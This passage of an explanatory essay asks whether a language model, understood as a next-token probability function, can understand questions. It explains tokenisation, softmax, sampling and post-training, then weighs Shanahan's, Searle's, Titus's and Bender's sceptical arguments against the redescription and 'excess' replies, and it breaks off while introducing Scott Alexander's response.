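# Can a Probability Function Be Intelligent? What a Language Model's Answers Show About Its Internal Process

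## What it means to call a language model a probability function

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. They answer questions on almost any subject, often correctly, but philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether anything in them understands the questions. Much of the disagreement is about what follows from describing the model as a probability function over words. Some think this description rules out understanding, while others think it settles very little.

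The phrase "language model" has two uses, which people tend to mix in this argument. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) separates the everyday use, for an assistant that converses and acts in the world, from the technical use, for a system that assigns probabilities to the next word. A language model is a probability function only in the technical sense.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

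A language model reads and writes tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In the lecture notes *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, including "tick" and "led" for "tickled" and "ech", "id" and "na" for "echidna". Most tokens in English roughly match words. Words in other languages split into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

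Developers fix the full list of tokens, the vocabulary, before training starts. Given some text, the model returns one probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. This list is the next-token distribution, written P(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". For the text "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

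| Next token | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The network first produces a score for each token. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into the probabilities in the third column by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four results.

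A program turns the distribution into text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model receives "So long and thanks for all" and returns a new distribution, in which "the" has 0.77. The last two columns of the table show a common adjustment, in which the scores are divided by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the formula is applied. This shifts probability towards the most likely token. At temperatures close to zero, the program in effect always picks the most likely token, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive.

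The word "function" fits because a language model with fixed trained parameters pairs each text with one probability distribution. Chance enters when an output is drawn from that distribution.

Longer stretches of text get their probability from the product rule: multiply the probability of each token given everything before it. For a text of n tokens,

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

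In the toy example, the probability that "So long and thanks for" continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

A useful model has to give some probability even to phrases with no recorded use, so these numbers can't simply be counts of how often people have written each phrase. When Williamson wrote his notes, for example, a Google search found no instance of "tickled an echidna" on the internet. The model learns to assign probabilities through training. Developers start with a network whose output is close to random and run it over a very large body of text. At each position, they compare its distribution with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives 2.53. They then adjust the network's parameters to lower the average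 penalty. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which estimates how human text continues. What a system needs inside it to make that estimate well is disputed.

### What post-training changes

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a base model as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. This makes it a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They usually start with more next-token prediction, this time on chosen example conversations, so that the model learns to continue text the way those examples do. Then people mark which of two answers is better, or a program checks whether a solution is right, and training raises the probability of answers that do well.

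After post-training, the probability of a whole response is still the product of its next-token probabilities, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains. But the goal is now to find the distribution whose responses earn the highest reward, and the reward need not measure how likely a person would be to write them. Developers commonly keep the new model close to the base model, which is why *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. For example, if most people who write about a question repeat a popular mistake, a good base model gives that mistake a high probability. Post-training for correct answers can move most of the probability to the truth, even though people still write the same things.

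Researchers can measure the shift. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models with versions trained on human ratings. The rated versions were worse at next-token prediction on ordinary web text, on news and even on the kind of chat data that the ratings covered, and extra training on the same texts did not close the gap. On their own output, the post-trained models gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in dialogue. Their base models gave a human's next words about the same probability as their own continuations, as expected of an estimate of human text, while the post-trained versions gave their own words a far higher probability than the human's.

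How narrow the distribution becomes depends on what the model is reading. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports measurements of entropy, which is zero when one token holds all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. For the post-trained model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. These values are equivalent to roughly one and nearly six equally likely tokens, respectively. Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so this comparison alone proves little. But the model also showed lower entropy on its own answers than on other models' answers to the same prompts, and its base version showed no such difference.

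The break with human text is only partial. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict some 26 million human responses from psychology experiments. Post-training nearly always made the predictions worse, but the effects were small on average, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training. The loss has grown in newer generations of the one model family they tracked. However, a model trained further on human responses from such experiments predicted people better than its base model did, on tasks it had not been trained on. So the loss depends on what developers train for, and different training can reverse it.

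"It estimates which words people would write next" describes a base model well, but it describes an assistant's post-trained model only loosely. When a post-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, the number is closer to a measure of how strongly the model is disposed to answer "yes" than to an estimate of how likely people would be to write it.

### The model and what people build on it

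People chat with a system built around a language model, not directly with its next-token distribution. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes what he calls the bare-bones model, meaning the network and its trained parameters, from the system around it. In his example, a user asks which country lies south of Rwanda. The system adds a hidden passage before the question, a script in which a user talks to a knowledgeable AI agent, and the model continues the script. Commercial assistants still use hidden text of this kind. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the instructions for Anthropic's assistant Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words.

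An agent adds notes that persist from step to step, programs that the model can run, and software that feeds the results back in. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 test report on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much such additions can matter. In a minimal setup, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7%. In a setup that also preserved its intermediate reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions, the same model reached 99.9%. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and execute code, and advises reading those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

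We therefore can't assume that an agent's successes are also the bare model's, or that the bare model's limits also apply to the agent. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. On his view or Shanahan's, proving that the bare model understands nothing would not be enough to prove that the assistant understands nothing.

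### One function, three procedures

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output. It does not specify the procedure, or steps, for computing that output, and many procedures can compute the same function.

Suppose a system receives a row of four digits, each 0 or 1, and is asked whether the row has an even number of 1s. It returns a probability distribution over two tokens, "yes" and "no", and always gives the correct token a probability of 0.99. For example, it gives 0.99 to "yes" for 1001, which has two 1s, and 0.99 to "no" for 1011, which has three. An engineer could build this system in at least three ways.

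- **A table.** The system stores all sixteen possible rows with the answer beside each. It finds 1011 in the list and reads off "no".
- **A count.** The system goes through the row and adds up the 1s. For 1011 the total is three, and three is odd.
- **A flipped bit.** The system stores a single bit that starts at "even" and flips at every 1. For 1011 it goes to "odd", stays there at the 0, flips to "even" and flips again to "odd".

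Someone who sees only the outputs cannot distinguish the three systems, even by testing all sixteen rows on each. The 0.99 doesn't help, because each procedure produces the correct answer every time, and the remaining 0.01 is introduced at the last step, when the system converts its answer into probabilities. If a program samples from the output, about one reply in a hundred will be wrong, even though there was no error in the counting or the flipping.

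The three systems still work differently. Halfway through the row, the counting system holds a running total, while the bit-flipping system holds only "odd" or "even". The table doubles in size with every extra digit and needs over a million entries for rows of twenty, but the bit-flipping system needs only one bit for rows of any length. The three compute the same function only because the rows are fixed at four digits; the table has no entry for a row of five.

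The technical definition of a language model covers only the function it computes, not how it computes it. Jurafsky and Martin at one point treat the network as a black box that takes in tokens and outputs a probability distribution, and older models that counted word sequences meet the same definition. Engineers know a modern network's procedure in one sense, since they can inspect every multiplication. Whether that arithmetic amounts to something like looking up, counting or something else is a further question, which the definition doesn't settle.

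### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

People who ask whether such a system is intelligent may mean different things. They may be asking whether it behaves intelligently across varied and unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize offers evidence of such behavior. With the fuller setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels.

Or they may be asking about semantic understanding, that is, whether the system grasps what words and sentences mean, including what they are about and what would make them true. The bit-flipping system answers as well as anyone on its one narrow task, but hardly anybody would say that it grasps what "even" means. Consciousness is a separate question, about whether the system has experiences at all.

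A philosopher could hold that only a conscious being understands anything, or that understanding is nothing more than the right sort of behaviour. Both claims need an argument, and a writer who uses "intelligent" loosely can assume either one without giving it. Millière and Buckner observe that authors in different disciplines use words such as "understanding" and "reasoning" differently, and that unstated assumptions often determine what a researcher will count as evidence.

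### Two claims

Shanahan gives the reasoning behind the claim that a probability function cannot understand. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model returns "Neil Armstrong". He argues that the person has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of publicly available text. His conclusions concern knowledge and belief, and he takes no stand on meaning, so the claim about understanding goes further than he does. He adds that fine-tuning on human feedback leaves his point intact. The measurements of post-trained models count against the literal wording of his point, since those models no longer track the statistics of public text very closely. However, a sceptic could reword it to say that the model returns whichever words training has favoured.

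The other claim is that correct answers do not reveal the process that produced them. In the even-number case, three procedures give the same sixteen correct answers, which proves the claim on a small scale. Philosophers have long used the example of a much larger table of ready-made replies to object to behavioural tests of intelligence. It is less clear that the claim holds for systems that face inputs nobody could have listed in advance.

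A sceptic about language models may want to claim both that a model does not understand because it returns probabilities, and that a model's outputs do not reveal the process that produced them. But returning probabilities is a fact about the model's outputs. If outputs do not reveal the process, then this fact does not reveal it either, and the sceptic has to say what else supports the conclusion that the model does not understand.

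## The case that a system that outputs word probabilities cannot understand a question

Philosophers and linguists who deny that language models understand questions rarely argue from probabilities alone. They also make a claim about what knowledge requires, what a computer program can do, or what a model can learn from text. Shanahan comes closest to arguing from probabilities alone, but he too needs a further claim.

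### Shanahan on knowing which word comes next

Shanahan treats the prompt about the first person on the Moon as a question about likely words, and compares it with two others. The model will most likely reply "little star" to "Twinkle twinkle", and it replies "the Shire" to "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". For us, these cases are quite different. Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary one, and the only fact about the little star is that the words occur in a rhyme. The model handles all three the same way, by returning likely words.

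He concludes that knowing which word comes next is different from knowing a fact. Someone could know that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. He calls confusing the two a category mistake, which the rhyme illustrates. A person can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state anything.

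So far this shows only that the two kinds of knowledge differ. A geography teacher has both, and for all the example shows, a model might have both as well. Shanahan therefore needs further premises, and he has them. In full, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. All that a bare-bones model does is return a next-token distribution.
2. Nothing believes or knows a fact about our shared world, in the full sense, unless it can tell truth from falsehood. This includes changing its beliefs in the light of evidence from that world.
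3. A bare-bones model has no access to any reality outside the text against which to measure its words. Nor does it have any other test of truth, such as agreement with other speakers.
4. So a bare-bones model does not, in the full sense, believe or know anything.

Only the first premise mentions probabilities, and the argument depends mostly on the second and third. Shanahan's comparison with an encyclopedia shows this. An encyclopedia returns no probabilities, and we still wouldn't say that it literally knows the fact about Burundi that it contains.

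Shanahan considers the objection that training might have produced mechanisms inside the model that deserve to be called knowledge. He answers that no such mechanism can be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true. He is right if he means that the bare model can't check its words against the world. But he could also mean that nothing inside the model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, and that doesn't follow from being unable to check. A reader shut in a library can't check the books against the world either, but can still notice which claims fit together. Only experiments can show whether anything similar happens in a model.

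He also denies that a simple chatbot has communicative intent, meaning an intention to convey something to someone. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob her question about Rwanda, then asks a chatbot. Bob knows that the question comes from Alice, has an idea of what she wants to find out, and intends to change what she believes. The chatbot gives the same answer without any of this knowledge or intention. Shanahan writes that it has no understanding of what the person wants to know. This is the closest he comes to claiming that a model cannot understand a question, but his point is about understanding the person who asks, not the meaning of the words.

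### What he leaves open, and what he later clarified

Shanahan is less sure about reasoning. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean, so a system does not need contact with the world to draw this conclusion. His concern is whether we can trust a language model's reasoning. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because its steps mirror those of a valid argument. To trust a language model in the same way, we would have to look inside it and find a mechanism that does the same.

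Shanahan also says that a system built on a language model could, in principle, deserve to be described as having beliefs. His doubts lessen, but remain, as developers connect the model to the world. A model trained on captioned pictures may answer "dog" because the picture shows a kennel, which often appears beside dogs. SayCan, a robot that carries out household instructions, does better. A language model proposes actions such as finding a sponge, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which are currently possible. But SayCan's language model still learned from text alone, and the robot uses language in very limited ways, so Shanahan advises caution there too.

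Some readers took Shanahan to be saying that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects this reading and regrets the sentences that suggested it. He asks when "belief" is the right word to use. He takes this approach from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains, that words get their significance from their roles in shared human activities. For Shanahan, the word "belief" belongs primarily to situations in which someone finds something out and then acts or speaks differently. For example, a person can find out whether a pot is full of water by walking over and looking, but a simple chatbot can't.

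He then describes a series of systems, from the bare model to the chatbot, to models that take images, to systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally to robots and characters in simulated worlds. At each step, "belief" needs fewer caveats. His position has hardly changed, since he still judges the simple chatbot as he did before, and he had already noted in the earlier paper that "really" was not a claim about hidden metaphysical facts. But it gives the sceptics who quote him less support than they may suppose, because an assistant that reads images, searches the web and runs code is already further along this series than the chatbot he was judging in 2022.

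### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made a much more general argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer "no" when asked, and so did a program by the computer scientist Roger Schank, which drew on stored information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

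Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but a rulebook in English tells him how to match symbols by their shapes alone and which ones to pass back out. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers, but he knows none of this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and to the people outside, his answers to those are just as good. But he understands the English and none of the Chinese, and a computer that follows the same rules has nothing that he lacks.

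The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's own summary from 2010, which comes to this:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They work on symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have semantic contents. Their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntactic operations alone are not enough to produce semantic contents.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for a mind.

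The room is there to support the third premise, since Searle has all the syntax in it and gets no meaning out of it.

Searle thinks that machines can understand, because brains are machines and brains understand. In his view, brains do this through their chemical and physical powers, and other materials might have such powers too. But he denies that anything understands solely because it runs the right program.

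Searle claims that no formal procedure, not even the best one, is enough for understanding. This is much stronger than the point that several procedures can produce the same answers, which he notes is not his argument. He would hold the same view even if researchers found that a language model answers by careful inference and not from a stored list.

### From written rules to learned statistics

Schank and his colleagues wrote their program by hand, whereas a language model picks "Burundi" using parameters set by training. Does the argument still apply to a language model?

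Suppose the man in the room has all of a model's parameters written in ledgers. When a question arrives in Chinese, he looks up the numbers for its tokens, multiplies and adds as his instructions tell him, and rolls dice to sample each token of the reply. With a large model, a single token would take him longer than a lifetime, but the argument doesn't depend on speed. At the end he understands no more Chinese than when he began. He could even do the training by hand, since adjusting the parameters is also arithmetic.

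Searle claimed this generality from the start, writing that his argument does not depend on the details of Schank's programs and covers any purely formal principles. In words that could almost describe a language model, he wrote that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The philosopher Peter Winch had put the statistical version more directly in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), writing that understanding Chinese is not a matter of having a firm grasp of how probable the various Chinese words are.

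So the logic carries over, with the dice as a small addition. I think it is less clear that the intuition does.

The rules for a restaurant story are few enough that a reader can imagine following them and find no understanding there. Nobody can do the same with billions of learned numbers, and the man's report that they mean nothing to him is weak evidence about what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that Alan Turing wrote about in 1948, which a person could carry out with pencil and paper without knowing how to play, or even that the symbols are chess moves. People outside the room might still face a strong opponent, and they couldn't tell from the operator's ignorance whether anything in the room was playing chess.

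### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of the system that answers the questions. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and as a whole it understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story is about hamburgers. Searle adds that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things, since at some level of description a stomach processes information.

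Several critics reply that memorising the program does not turn the man into the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the result to two persons in one head. Cole argues that if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast or what it thinks of Mao, the answers will not be Searle's and will not draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them does not show that nobody does. This version of the reply fits with Chalmers's view that people who use a chatbot talk to a virtual entity and not to the hardware.

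None of this shows that there is a second mind in the room. Searle complains that his opponents' only reason to believe in one is that the answers are good, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. His complaint seems fair, but it doesn't restore his argument. He would have to rule out the possibility that something other than the man understands, and the man's ignorance doesn't do that.

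According to the robot reply, a computer could connect its symbols to the things they stand for if it had a television camera to see through and arms and legs to act with. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are only more symbols. He would presumably say the same of a language model that accepts images, since the network receives a picture as more rows of numbers.

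Shanahan thinks each connection to the world makes it more reasonable to speak of belief, while Searle thinks a connection adds nothing to what the program contributes. Searle's answer again depends on what the man inside can tell. Defenders of the robot reply can say that a symbol stands for hamburgers partly because hamburgers cause the camera to send it, whether or not the man knows about the camera.

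In the brain-simulator reply, a program reproduces each neuron firing in a native Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, whose connections correspond to the synapses in her brain. The man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he finds it absurd to suppose that the two together do. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding.

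This answer commits Searle to saying that a perfect simulation of a fluent speaker understands nothing, even though it produces her answers through the same pattern of steps. On his view, then, a language model's failure to understand has little to do with predicting words or with working differently from us. Cole challenges the intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it hard to believe that passing signals to one another produces someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. Searle can answer that neurons have the right causal powers and pipes lack them, but he doesn't say which powers these are and calls that an empirical question.

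Searle concedes that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to believe it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We would drop that belief once we could explain the behaviour without assuming a mind. This suggests a different argument about language models, in which the sceptic only has to offer a better explanation of their answers, without proving that understanding is impossible.

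### Titus on the statistics of occurrence

The philosopher Lisa Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, makes that kind of argument. Her targets are what she calls statistics-of-occurrence models. Developers train these on large amounts of text so that they track where words appear and which words appear near them. She counts GPT-3 and ChatGPT among them, along with older systems. Her case comes to this:

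1. A system understands meanings only if those meanings help to explain, causally, how it works and what it does. She calls this the Functioning Criterion.
2. People use words meaningfully and systematically, so the places where a word turns up in text correlate closely with what it means.
3. A model that responds only to where words occur will therefore produce text that looks meaningful.
4. This explanation of the model's success is simpler than one that adds a sensitivity to meaning, and both sides already accept the facts it relies on.
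5. So, without further evidence, we should conclude that the model does not understand.

The Functioning Criterion is a necessary condition for understanding, and Titus leaves open whether understanding also requires consciousness or a body. A system whose every step is formal could still meet the criterion if the best explanation of its steps appeals to what its internal states mean. Titus differs here from Searle, for whom no formal system qualifies.

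She separates carrying information from functioning by it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use them to work out how old it is. Titus's own example is Word2Vec, an older system that learns a row of numbers, or vector, for each word from the words that tend to appear nearby. Researchers test it with analogies such as "Switzerland is to Swiss as Cambodia is to what?" They solve

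vec(Switzerland) − vec(Swiss) = vec(Cambodia) − x

and look for the word whose vector lies closest to x. If it is "Cambodian", they count the answer as correct. On a set of analogies about meaning, one version of the system got 55% right and another got 24%. The vectors plainly carry information about countries and nationalities. But we can explain the result by saying that "Cambodia" and "Cambodian" differ in where they occur in much the same way as "Switzerland" and "Swiss" do. Nationality doesn't have to come into it.

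On this view, a system can also make human-like mistakes without understanding the question. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about discrimination. They tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Sudeep Bhatia reported in 2017 that three word-vector models gave the same wrong answer, and he took this as a sign that something similar underlies human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's simply turn up more often near the word "feminist", a pattern a system can use without any grasp of what a feminist is.

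Titus argues that a model can handle even harder tasks, such as summarising an article, by picking up patterns of occurrence, because texts are full of cues such as repeated terms, opening sentences and phrases like "I will argue that". She rejects the idea that meaning is only such patterns. If it were, our judgements about Linda would be about words, when they seem to be about people and what they are like. To say that the model understands, we would have to give up much of what we mean when we say that people understand.

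The reply Titus takes most seriously is that models trained to predict words have come to respond to meaning because doing so helps them predict. To test this, researchers would propose a causal account of a model in which certain internal states stand for certain meanings, then find those states, alter them, and see whether the output changes as the account predicts. Titus thinks this approach is promising, but the example she examines used BERT, an older model that researchers had further trained on sentences labelled for exactly the structure they then looked for. She also wants such studies to show that an account based on meaning explains the model better than one based on word statistics. She grants that she hasn't definitively shown that the models lack understanding.

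Titus's argument depends on the claim that the statistical explanation is the better one. One reason to doubt this claim is that the two explanations may not compete. A model could get the statistics of words right by responding to meaning, in which case both would be true. Her appeal to simplicity would then be much weaker, because saying that a model tracks word statistics doesn't explain how it does so.

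Training has also changed since Titus wrote. She concluded that human feedback probably hadn't made ChatGPT sensitive to truth. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained in a similar way, scored about twice as high as GPT-3 for truthfulness, but nearly all of the gain came from replacing wrong answers with replies such as "I have no comment". She also quoted OpenAI's admission that this training had no source of truth. Models now also train on problems where a program checks the solution, which gives that part of the training a source of truth. Titus's alternative explanation fits these models less well, because they are no longer shaped only by where words occur in text, though this doesn't show that they grasp what words mean.

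### Stochastic parrots and communicative intent

The best-known phrase on this side of the debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that is mostly about the costs and risks of ever larger models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, a description quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). On this account, the model combines forms according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning.

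Their argument is based on how people communicate. When two people talk, each has some idea of what the other knows and is trying to do, and they arrive at a meaning together. A language model is trained only on the text these exchanges produce, so its training never involves sharing a thought with a listener. When we read its output, we imagine a speaker who means something, because we are used to treating fluent sentences as somebody's message. Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued in 2020, using a thought experiment about an eavesdropping octopus, that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone.

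The description combines a claim about procedure with a claim about intent. The first, that a model stitches together pieces of its training text, is hard to defend if taken literally. Shanahan, who shares much of Bender's caution, says that models sometimes solve reasoning problems that aren't in their training text, which they couldn't do by cutting and pasting fragments of it. In his example, the lines "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy" are followed by "crick, crack ->", and the natural continuation is "cruck". A model can get this by completing the pattern, without having seen these particular words together. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, which Shanahan co-wrote, accordingly says that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots.

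The claim that a model has no intent to communicate doesn't depend on the claim that it stitches words together. A model could complete patterns of any complexity and still have no such intent, and Shanahan makes the same point when he compares the chatbot with Bob. But a lack of intent doesn't by itself show that the model doesn't understand the question. A person who overhears a question on a train can understand it without intending to say anything to anyone. Bender and her colleagues can reply that understanding words requires grasping what a speaker means by them. A critic would then ask why a model couldn't learn to work out a speaker's intentions without having any of its own.

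### Which arguments depend on probability

One way to sort these arguments is to change only the system's output. Suppose developers hide the next-token distribution, always choose the most likely token and show only the finished reply. Given the Moon prompt, the system now returns "Neil Armstrong" without any probabilities. Its training, parameters and connections to the world are unchanged.

| Argument | What it rests on | After the change of output |
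|---|---|---|
| We only ask the model which words are likely | Probabilities | Fails as worded |
| The model can't check its words against the world | A lack of access to the world | Still applies |
| The Chinese room | Being a computer program | Still applies |
| Word statistics explain the answers | Training data | Still applies |
| There is no communicative intent behind the text | Training data | Still applies, without the word "stochastic" |

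Only the argument in the first row depends on probability. Its defender can say that the hidden system still finds its answer by ranking likely words, but then the argument is about the procedure or the training rather than the output. Shanahan himself has to reword the point for post-trained models. He imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump, and a model that raters have steered towards neutral answers. He says that anyone who prompts this model with "Boris Frump is a" is asking for likely words *that the raters would approve of*. In any case, a fluent speaker could write down the odds for the next word of a question and still understand the question.

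The arguments from training data still apply when the output changes, but new evidence could overturn them. By Titus's own standard, experiments showing that a model responds to meaning would count against her argument, whatever text the model had learned from. Shanahan also argues that the finished model matters more than how it came about. He imagines an astronomical number of human raters who start with a model that produces random strings and reward any output that seems to make sense. After an immense length of time, he suggests, they would have a model about as capable as one that had learned from text.

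The argument that the system lacks access to the world weakens as developers let it look things up, take in images and act. The argument also applies equally to an encyclopedia, so it doesn't identify anything special about predicting words.

Searle's Chinese room is the only one of these arguments that would justify the word "cannot". If it is sound, it also shows that a chess program, a theorem prover and a simulated brain cannot understand. So it doesn't support the view that a language model cannot understand *because* it returns probabilities, while a different kind of program might.

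## The case that being a probability function rules nothing out

Several philosophers hold that the probabilities add nothing to the case against understanding, and that the popular phrase "it only predicts the next token" adds little. Many procedures can compute the same function, so a description of a system's output can't rule out any procedure that would produce it. A sceptic would have to show that nothing that understands could produce a list of probabilities. Yet when a weather forecaster studies the pressure charts, works out where the front is heading and announces a 70% chance of rain, nobody takes the 70% as a sign that she doesn't understand the weather.

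Millière and Buckner call this kind of mistake the Redescription Fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). A critic commits it by arguing that a system can't model some cognitive capacity simply because we can also describe its operations in humbler terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction. They were defending language models as scientific models of human abilities, but people make the same mistake in arguments about understanding. Searle doesn't, because he gives a separate reason for thinking that no formal procedure is enough for understanding.

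### The argument from excess

If returning probabilities for the next word ruled out understanding, it would rule it out in people too. Suppose we ask a geography teacher which country lies south of Rwanda. Given everything she has heard in her life, up to the last word of our question, there is some probability that her next word is "Burundi", a smaller one that it is "Tanzania", and a smaller one still that it is "sorry". We can write this as

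P(next word | everything heard so far),

which has the same form as a language model's distribution. The product rule then gives a probability for her whole reply. So there is a function that pairs every possible history with a distribution over the teacher's next word. If this were enough to show that a speaker doesn't understand, the teacher wouldn't understand our question.

Her answer also depends on what she has seen and how tired she is, but we can add those facts after the bar and still have a conditional probability. If nothing in her brain is random, the function gives one word a probability of 1, much as a language model does in effect when the temperature is close to zero. Nobody could write the teacher's function down, but that hardly affects whether she understands us.

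The argument refutes the premise that nothing describable by a probability function can understand. It doesn't show that people and models are alike in any other way.

### Fitting a function and being trained to compute it

A sceptic can answer that a probability function only describes a person, whereas developers build and train a model to be one. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) describes language models as, at their core, statistical systems that manipulate language. It calls this task "fundamentally different from that of humans", who use language to achieve goals in the world. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) argues that a model trained to produce plausible text in effect treats frequency as truth.

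There is a real difference between following an equation, as the Moon does, and solving it, as a navigation computer is built to do. But the sceptic also needs to show that a system trained to predict words must do it without understanding. Suppose a company pays a translator for years to guess the next word of articles she has never seen, and bases her pay only on accuracy. She would use what she knows about grammar and the articles' subjects, and this training would not take away her understanding.

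The sceptic will say that the translator already understood language when she took the job, while a model starts from random numbers. This is fair, but it changes the question to whether learning to predict can *produce* understanding, and the developers' goal of prediction doesn't settle that.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein object that the "stochastic parrot" argument overgeneralises, because human thought also involves a good deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (2024), Gomes and Shyam point to research on how listeners predict upcoming words from the sentence so far, though they grant that prediction may not be central to how people learn a language. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) goes further and calls prediction a core principle of human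 language processing.

But the same paper also offers some support for the sceptic's view. Recent models are much more accurate than people at predicting the next word, partly because they remember more of their training text and more of what came earlier on the page. A system that outperforms people by remembering more may not be doing the task the way people do. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also reports limits of the technique. So the training objective can affect what a model is able to do, but it is a much stronger claim that a model trained on this objective can't understand anything.

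### Alexander on the task and what goes on inside

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper showed how far today's assistants are from bare text prediction. She ran a small predictor on her laptop and asked it who was president in 1880. It continued the text with invented political history in the style of a textbook. Some of her readers replied that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction.

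Scott Alexander answered them in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts the readers' description but argues that prediction is the task that shaped the system, and that this doesn't tell us what the model is doing when it answers. Evolution likewise shaped human beings through survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about having children.

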